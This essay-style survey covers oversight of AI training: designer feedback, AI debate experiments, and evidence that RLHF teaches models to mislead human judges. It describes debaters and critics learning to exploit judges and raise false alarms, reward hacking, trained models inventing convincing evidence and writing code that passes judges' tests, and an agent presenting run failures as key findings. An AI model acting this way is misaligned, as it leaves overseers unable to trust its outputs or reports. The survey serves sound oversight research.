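The Jobindex developers could treat a redesign as evidence of a fault without adopting it, and someone training an AI system can do the same. If the hotel's page had come from a model, a version without the card logos would be a bad example to imitate, because it would teach the model to leave out information that customers need. But comparing it with the original shows that the logos were the problem, just as the bad edit to the drug summary still picked out the right word. To benefit, the training method has to use the location of the change and ignore the replacement, though needless changes would still mislead it.

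Developers can also ask what a complaint means. A developer at Jobindex gave the example of an evaluator who says the password is too short. The developer would ask "too short for what?", since a short password is easy to remember. If the evaluator meant that a hacker could guess it and steal personal information, they could discuss that problem. An ordinary training algorithm receives only the original comment, and the judge who wrote it may have finished work weeks earlier.

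An experiment at Apple shows what can happen when a model has to act on such comments alone. For *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), 21 professional designers responded in four ways to screens that a language model had designed. They chose the better of two screens, wrote comments, drew boxes on the screen and commented on each one (which the team calls sketching), or revised the design themselves. A language model rewrote the screens to follow the comments and sketches, and the team treated each rewritten or revised screen as preferable to the original. Six of the researchers then chose the screen they preferred from each of a set of pairs, without knowing which one was supposed to be better.

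| Designers' response | Screens or pairs covered | Researchers agreed on the better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two screens | 1,063 | 49% |
| Comments | 152 | 57% |
| Sketches with comments | 181 | 64% |
| Revisions | 64 | 76% |

The researchers agreed with the designers' choices between two screens no more often than expected by chance, and agreed most often with their revisions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the team had filtered out the worst screens beforehand. Designers therefore often had to choose between two screens of similar quality, whereas a designer who revised a screen could create a clear difference.

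Comments did only slightly better than chance. They tended to be general, such as "poor information hierarchy", so the language model had to guess what would count as an improvement. Sketches more often contained a specific instruction for part of the screen, such as "make this text larger". The team suspects that the model couldn't carry out some of the general comments, and expects stronger models to do better.

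The team also trained models on each kind of feedback. Each designer had spent 10.5 minutes on each method, so the comparison held labour equal, unlike OpenAI's comparisons of preferences and demonstrations. Training on sketches or revisions improved the original model. Training on comments or on choices between screens made no difference or made the model slightly worse. Sketches worked best, probably because the designers had produced nearly three times as many sketches as revisions.

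The same six researchers judged the trained models, with only about 27 comparisons for each pair of models, so the ranking is uncertain. Even so, the experiment gives some reason to ask for fixes when the judges are skilled designers. A designer could revise only three screens in the time it took to make about 50 choices between screens, ten and a half minutes, but the model trained on revisions still ranked higher.

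## Debate: judges who are shown the alleged fault

Usability evaluators who overlooked a problem mostly agree that it is one when somebody points it out, and programmers can confirm a bug more easily than find it. Debate is a way of training AI systems that relies on this difference. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may know much less than either decides between them. The judge doesn't have to find the fault, because the opposing system has a reason to find it.

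### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. For the drug summary, it could go as follows:

1. One AI system answers that the drug halved deaths.
2. Its opponent argues that this is wrong, and quotes the sentence in the source that reports hospital admissions.
3. The first system replies, perhaps by quoting another sentence that mentions deaths.
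4. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge picks a winner.
5. In training, the winner receives a higher reward than the loser, so both systems learn to argue in whatever way persuades the judge.

The method rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the system with the right answer will usually win, and training will favour right answers.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for a single answer and the judge can ask it questions. In most experiments, they make the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time.

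A debate can also reduce how much the judge has to check. A judge who is right about any one step of an argument 95% of the time would get through 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. If the opponent disputes a single step, the judge has to be right only about that one. However, people may not be good at judging single steps. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

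Debate experiments test whether people can recognise a real fault that an opponent points out and dismiss an invented one. None of the experiments in this section asked a group of judges to write the right answer themselves, so the results can't show whether people detect failures more reliably than they fix them.

In most of the human experiments, the judge also chooses between two answers instead of flagging a faulty one. A judge who sees "The drug halved deaths" beside "The drug halved hospital admissions" may pick the second because it sounds more modest, without noticing anything wrong with the first. With only two answers, rejecting one means accepting the other, so the judge never has to look for a fix.

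### Stories that the judge had not read

The early human experiments used reading-comprehension questions about short stories. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes a version in which the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge had not. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) summarises earlier results on debate. Parrish et al. (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate. Michael et al. (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan et al. (2024) found that debates between strong AI models also helped judges who could not see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

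These results are hard to interpret because a judge who hasn't read the story learns something from every quotation, even one that exposes no fault. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrank in experiments where the judge could see the passage, which suggests that part of that advantage came from giving the judge evidence. In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton used weak AI models to judge stronger ones. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

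### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people already had strong opinions about. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it, recruited from 650 candidates. They decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They answered, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and then answered again. The AI systems had relevant scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask them questions.

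The table gives the percentage of right answers in 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate helped both the judges with mainstream views and the sceptics by about seven points. Consultancy made the mainstream judges considerably worse and the sceptics somewhat better, so debate's advantage over consultancy among sceptics was small enough to be due to chance.

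The consultancy judges did badly because they trusted consultants who were wrong. By Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges gave the right final answer 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it, but 37% when the consultant argued against it. About half of the judges who had the right answer at first gave it up after a consultant argued for the wrong one.

Consultancy's poor average therefore depends on how often the consultant was wrong. If judges had behaved the same way with a consultant who was right 70% of the time, they would have been as accurate as the judges who saw debates. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) similarly argue that beating such a consultant only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time. They also object to measuring success by the judge's accuracy,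 because a judge who believed everything a truthful AI system said would be very accurate but would do nothing to keep the system truthful.

They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Their formula is

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. If a judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

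Counting the judges each side convinced gives a rough version of this measure for the COVID-19 study. Consultants convinced 84% of judges when they argued for the truth and 63% when they argued for a falsehood, a difference of 21 points. In debate, the truthful side won 70% of the time and the other side 30%, a difference of 40 points. On this evidence, debate would give a system in training a stronger incentive to be truthful, even if people with a good consultant were equally accurate.

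Some of this advantage could come from comparing two positions instead of passing or flagging one, rather than from the opponent's rebuttals helping judges see faults. The consultancy judges rejected 37% of the wrong positions and 16% of the right ones. Under the simple version of signal detection theory described earlier, such judges would choose correctly about 68% of the time after hearing separate arguments for both answers, close to the 70% reached after debate. The estimate is rough because it treats the judge's prior knowledge as if it came from the arguments.

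Debate also gave judges a better sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. But someone who answered "50%" to every question would score 0.25, so even after debate the judges' confidence was not very informative.

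### Ten technologies that few people know about

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, including quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about a subject, then between a true and a false statement about one detail. They then read a debate about that detail and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, played both debaters, each of whom had three turns of up to 100 words.

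In one debate about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The debater defending the false statement argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Its opponent had already mentioned Concorde, a passenger jet that flew faster than sound. A judge who had heard of Concorde could reject the false argument without knowing American aviation policy.

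The study had 507 participants across five experiments, so each method's result comes from far fewer people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Sample | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a question about a different detail | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Majority vote of three people after debate | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 |
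| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but 57.6% is only 53 of 92 judges. If all 92 had guessed by coin toss, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group. Judges who learned nothing from the debate and guessed again would have risen to about 50%.

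The judges' changes of mind are better evidence that the debates helped. Of the 54 judges who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right at first (11%) switched to the wrong one. If the judges had simply guessed again, both groups would have switched equally often. In the consultancy experiment the rates were nearly equal, with 41% of the judges who were wrong and 44% of those who were right changing their answers.

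About half of the judges in each experiment held the false general belief, for example that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. The split among participants was already fairly even, and where it wasn't, the team randomly removed responses from the larger group. Having so many misinformed judges lowered the average accuracy. Judges with the true general belief were right 61.7% of the time before debate and 70.2% after, while those with the false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%. Debate helped the misinformed judges more, but they were still wrong more often than right.

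The researchers wrote the statements themselves and no experts checked them, so the errors in the answer key are unknown. In the supersonic debate, the debater defending the true statement dated the ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial service to 1976. If those dates are right, hardly any market existed for the ban to constrain.

### Do several judges do better?

The votes produced the highest accuracy in the study. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards by combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate but never met. In the weighted version, confident judges' answers counted for more.

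A vote can also make a shared mistake more likely to prevail. The majority of three independent judges is right 78% of the time if each judge is right 70% of the time, but only 41% of the time if each is right 44% of the time. The results followed this pattern. After debate, a simple majority vote was right in 83% of the groups where most members started with the true general belief, but in only 42% of the groups where most started with the false one.

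Talking to each other didn't help the judges either. In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Asking judges how sure they are may be more useful. In Carro and colleagues' sample for this analysis, 61% of all judgements after debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train only on the confident verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of the judgements. Confidence is a poor guide when the AI argues without an opponent, as in consultancy, which raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly.

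### Judges who expect the AI system to be right

Many judges will reasonably expect a capable AI system to be right most of the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this expectation affects judges' verdicts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult an AI model that they knew was usually right. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which resembles a debate with one turn on each side.

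People who read both arguments got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for those who did not, and the difference could be due to chance. The model alone got 75%. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who read both arguments did better than those who did not. The team had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. It does fit the idea that an opposing argument helps judges most when they are about to trust a wrong answer.

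The second study gave judges more time and no opponent. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first gave their own opinion and then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

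The freelancers with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting GPT-4's answer every time. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also got 73%. The list may have failed partly because many of its questions were unhelpful. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

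More worryingly, the freelancers' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This was true even of the 39 people who could earn an extra $15 for almost every right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the freelancers became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A wrong answer may contain many true statements, so a judge who checks them one by one can find plenty of support for it.

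A judge who can guess the AI system's answer may become biased towards it even without reading it. Developers can reduce this risk in a debate by not telling the judge which side the system would have chosen, but this doesn't work if the judge already knows, for example when the question is whether the system itself is safe.

At the time, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a method like debate than with the answer a leading model had chosen itself. The later study by Carro and colleagues was not such a test, because its consultants argued for answers the researchers had assigned.

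### A critic for a single answer

Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing flags, though with AI models as judges. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic did not have to supply hidden evidence. The critic also did not have to offer its own solution.

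The comparison was also fairer than in the human studies, because in the consultancy version the solver argued for the answer it had reached instead of an assigned one. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score (macro-F1) gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the evidence itself instead of summarising the other models' arguments.

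| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

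Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful because approving a wrong solution usually does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one.

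Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what it says. Neither condition held in the last two rows, where the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's objection as one opinion among others without testing it. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, gives a simpler condition, that the judge must have a minimum level of ability.

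One critique produced nearly all of the benefit. When the team removed the later rounds of argument, the judges in the first three pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Debate therefore looks much like the written critiques that helped OpenAI's contractors find bugs.

Results from AI judges may not carry over to human judges, or from human judges to AI. Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to AI models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human judges.

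### Training with debate

Verdicts that are accurate at first may become a poor training signal once the debaters adapt to the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first clear evidence that training models to debate can make the judge more accurate. Two teams have since used debate to train models to solve mathematics problems and found that debaters can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

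Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The trained model played both the solver and the critic. The judge read the solution and a short critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

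For comparison, they trained one model with the same judge but no critic, and another with a program that checked its final answers against the correct ones. The table gives the highest accuracy each model reached on new problems.

| Training | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the program, but that is only two percentage points. It mattered more after accuracy peaked. Without it, the solver learned to persuade the judge instead of solving problems, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment is especially valuable to them.

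The reward also, in effect, trained the critic to raise false alarms, which the judge then had to dismiss. Some of the critic's prompts told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real faults, but it got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems.

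A valid objection didn't always settle the verdict either, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. A judge who accepted the objection might then have to solve the problem alone, and so lose much of the benefit of being shown the fault.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the right answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. A critic that can detect a fault may still be unable to convince a weaker judge that the fault exists.

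Extra rounds of argument helped when the judge was weak. The team prevented the judge from reasoning at length and limited its responses to 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Letting the solver reply to the critique then kept the judge reliable for longer than a critique alone, but a reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from further rounds, but they didn't train their models, so the debaters had no chance to adapt.

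Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions without a critic. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge based its choices partly on things other than correctness.

The other team, Wells and colleagues, worked at about the same time. Kenton and colleagues say that Wells and colleagues' solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with unjustified objections and the judge became less reliable. They suspect the difference is partly due to the task, since the model Wells and colleagues started with could already solve most of the problems and recognise most of the errors.

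Kenton and colleagues' own results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, and they think that without some such restriction, training with debate would probably lead models to exploit the judge. But honest critics may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error to a judge who couldn't have found it.

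## Faults that judges cannot see, and training against their judgement

Debaters trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as can any other model trained on people's approval. Researchers usually test how well judges detect faults by using outputs from a model that has not trained against those judges. Training then changes which faults remain, so judges who did well in the test may do badly later even if they are just as careful.

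### How hidden faults spread

Suppose a model writes 100 summaries. Sixty are sound, 30 have a fault that every judge notices, and 10 have a fault that no judge notices. The judges catch 30 of the 40 faulty summaries, or 75%. If the developer removes those 30, the share of sound summaries rises from 60% to 86% (60 of 70), but the same judges would catch none of the faults in the remaining 10.

So far there are no more hidden faults than before. They become more common if judges like the outputs that contain them better than the sound ones. This is plausible, because a sound summary can claim only what the source supports, and "The drug halved deaths" is more impressive than a true sentence about hospital admissions. Suppose judges approve 90% of outputs with hidden faults and 60% of sound ones, and each round of training makes the model produce the two kinds in proportion to the approvals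 they received. After $n$ rounds, the ratio of outputs with hidden faults to sound ones is

$$\frac{10}{60} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^n$$

| Stage | Sound | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Judges approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original outputs | 60% | 30% | 10% | 45% |
| Without the flagged outputs | 86% | 0% | 14% | 64% |
| After one round | 80% | 0% | 20% | 66% |
| After three rounds | 64% | 0% | 36% | 71% |
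| After five rounds | 44% | 0% | 56% | 77% |

After five rounds, the outputs with hidden faults outnumber the sound ones. Approval rises at every stage, so a developer who tracked only approval would see steady progress.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the gap between 90% and 60%. If judges approved both kinds equally often, the ratio would stay at one to six however long training lasted. A judge who flags only real faults and passes everything else doesn't create a gap, so accurate flags are safer in this respect than preferences, which can also reward tone, length and confidence. But false alarms create a gap if sound outputs receive more of them, for example because a summary with honest caveats looks evasive.

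The standard penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model limits the damage. If the reward is the approval rate $r$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training to convergence multiplies the original share of each kind of output by $e^{r/\beta}$ (before rescaling the shares to add up to 100%). When $\beta$ is 0.15, 55% of outputs end up with hidden faults, about the same as after five rounds. When $\beta$ is 0.5, only 21% do, but another 10% still have visible faults. Training less hard against the judges' approval therefore also removes fewer of the faults that judges can see.

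Detectors can fail in a similar way without any training against them. Reviewers of academic papers have long treated clear prose and thorough description as signs of careful research. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that this did no harm when writing well took effort. Now that AI systems can write competent prose on demand, reviewers can no longer use polish to tell good papers from bad, and he proposes that they mostly ignore the writing.

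### Wentworth's software executive

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that if this cycle works for advanced AI, people will probably survive, because they can usually fix the problems they see. So he worries most about anything that stops them from seeing problems.

Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors. The dashboard looks better, but customers have the same trouble, and the software gradually gets worse because nobody knows what to repair. He thinks RLHF similarly fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. The model doesn't need to be capable or intend to deceive, because the training selects for faults that people systematically overlook.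 For this reason, he considers RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods.

Judging by the 100 summaries, this argument seems to combine two claims, one stronger than the other. Once developers remove the visible faults, the remaining ones are harder to see, but this is also true of ordinary bug fixing, which still improves the software. Hidden faults become more common only if the incentive favours them, as the executive's payments do. Whether RLHF favours them depends on what judges approve of, which has to be tested by experiment.

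Wentworth raises the objection against his own argument that organisations create incentives like the executive's all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that large organisations are notorious for hiding problems, which often become public only after a disaster, and that 20th-century people lacked the means to wipe out the species. His reply leaves out another reason organisations survive these incentives, which is that customers complain and auditors inspect the books, and nobody pays them for a low error count. AI developers can also look for evidence that was not part of the training reward. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) takes this position, accepting approval as part of oversight only if developers audit it against independent measures of oversight quality.

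An audit works only if the auditors know what to look for, and Wentworth doubts that they always will. He imagines asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator. The design works as promised, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have taken decades to reveal the harm.

In another of his examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from manure, coal and brimstone. One AI system warns him that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar. Even if the two systems debate, the lord knows too little to tell which is right. He could follow the recipe himself, but then he would be mixing explosives on the advice of a system he has no reason to trust. The example is an objection to debate as well as to RLHF, because pointing out a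 fault helps only if the judge can recognise it.

### The same judges before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known test of whether RLHF makes faults harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF, on two tasks with known right answers.

The judges for the reading task were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output.

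The team trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it used tests to imitate the judges. Judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with human judges' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

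| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' errors before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' errors after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at the tasks, but judges approved their outputs more often. The last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges' extra misses don't come from a change in which questions the model failed. The judges tried no less hard after training, since they used the full three minutes for reading in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

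Wen and colleagues found several reasons for the extra misses. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. When asked about open-access publishing, it invented a quotation with figures for the Australian economy, and a judge agreed because of the statistics. The untrained model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which was easy to notice.

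The trained programming model wrote tangled code that judges struggled to follow, so they relied on tests they wrote themselves. Its wrong programs could pass all of these tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was clear enough for judges to find the error easily.

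The team also trained a model with actual correctness as the reward. It got better at the task, and its wrong outputs misled judges far less often, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the problem. But the experiment can't separate the effect of people's judgements from the effect of reward models that imitated those judgements badly. For example, the judges whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet the model trained with that reward still misled judges who had three minutes.

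The three-minute limit also made the judges' task very hard. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Even before RLHF, the judges chose the wrong one of two options about 40% of the time. With more time, they might have caught much of the invented evidence. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and dated from 2023. The judges gave only overall verdicts, and Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether more detailed feedback, such as marking individual errors, would be harder to exploit.

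Much stronger models can also learn to mislead a judge, as Kenton's team found with an AI judge.

### The UK AI Security Institute on human judges

In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published several papers that treat human judgement as a weak point in AI training. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five bottlenecks:

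- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- People hold different values.
- They have limited attention and can get through only so much work.
- They are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't verify work that is beyond their expertise.

The first two can make judges flag the wrong things or disagree about what counts as a fault. The other three can hide faults completely, and they need different remedies. For example, more time would help a judge who had three minutes for a long passage, but not the medieval lord.

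*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a paper partly from the institute, describes the human judge as "fast becoming the weak link" as AI outputs grow longer and more complex. People make mistakes under time pressure, and training builds those mistakes into the system. Researchers have responded by giving judges AI assistance, but some early successes may not last. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods had seemed to help, and found that the judges probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

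In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider what happens when AI agents take over AI safety research. They argue that much of this research consists of tasks without clear criteria for success, where a person's approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Trial and error, the usual remedy, is dangerous here because developers who rely on an overly optimistic safety assessment may release a misaligned system before anybody finds the mistake. This could happen even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research.

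They also doubt that debate and similar methods can solve the problem, because these methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same faulty assumption, it could be as high as 20%. A judge who sees ten reassuring results may not know which case applies.

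These papers mostly argue that the problem exists and propose research on it. The UK AI Security Institute also lists it as an open problem in its Alignment Project, asking how to align a model that knows more about the task than the people judging it, even when other AI systems help those people.

### Do fixes escape the problem?

Training on demonstrations rewards the model for resembling what a person wrote. No judge chooses among the model's outputs, so a fault gains no advantage from being hard to see, unlike in the example with 100 summaries.

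Demonstrations have a different limit, because a model that only imitates people usually ends up about as good as they are. In the earlier example with 16 candidate summaries, a model that imitates demonstrators who are right 70% of the time will also be right about 70% of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the 15 wrong candidates, each gets only 2% of the probability, and a model that always chooses the most probable candidate will be right every time. Choosing this way does not correct mistakes that most demonstrators share, and nobody can demonstrate a task beyond human skill. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, from a team that overlaps with Voudouris and colleagues, notes that AI systems increasingly exceed human performance in competition mathematics and coding. In such fields, most people's demonstrations would teach a leading model to do worse.

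In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges also missed many faults in models trained only on demonstrations. Before RLHF, the models had learned to imitate people's answers and arguments or, for programming, correct solutions, yet judges approved 30% to 47% of their wrong outputs. RLHF then raised that rate by 18 to 24 percentage points. Training on correct programs didn't prevent hidden faults, because a model can learn from correct solutions and still make its own mistakes.

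Edits offer less protection than demonstrations, because hidden faults tend to survive editing, as the misspelled program name did in the corrected translation. However, a developer who keeps only the demonstrations that reviewers like is again selecting for whatever pleases reviewers. Since models now write most demonstrations, a model that learned to please judges may also pass its hidden faults on to models trained on its demonstrations.

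### Faults that people still find

If training had already hidden most faults from people, careful graders should find little wrong with the best current models. In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the results against the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees.

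*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of these standards on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a graphic, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

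The company repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

These results count against the strongest version of Wentworth's worry, because people who know a job well can still find many faults in the best models' work. A hurried judge would notice a cluttered graphic but miss some of the other faults, such as a false finding that looks real until somebody checks how the experiment worked. Unlike most judges of AI outputs, Epoch AI's graders knew what good work looked like in their own field. Their scores still leave out any faults they missed, so the models' true quality may be lower.

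When evaluation scores rise, the scores alone don't show whether AI agents are doing better work or have learned to make their faults less noticeable. For the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with the work of a paid professional. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best agent had matched or beaten the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Most of this rise is probably real progress, because evaluators can check the agent's work against the professional's.

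### Code changes that nobody reverted

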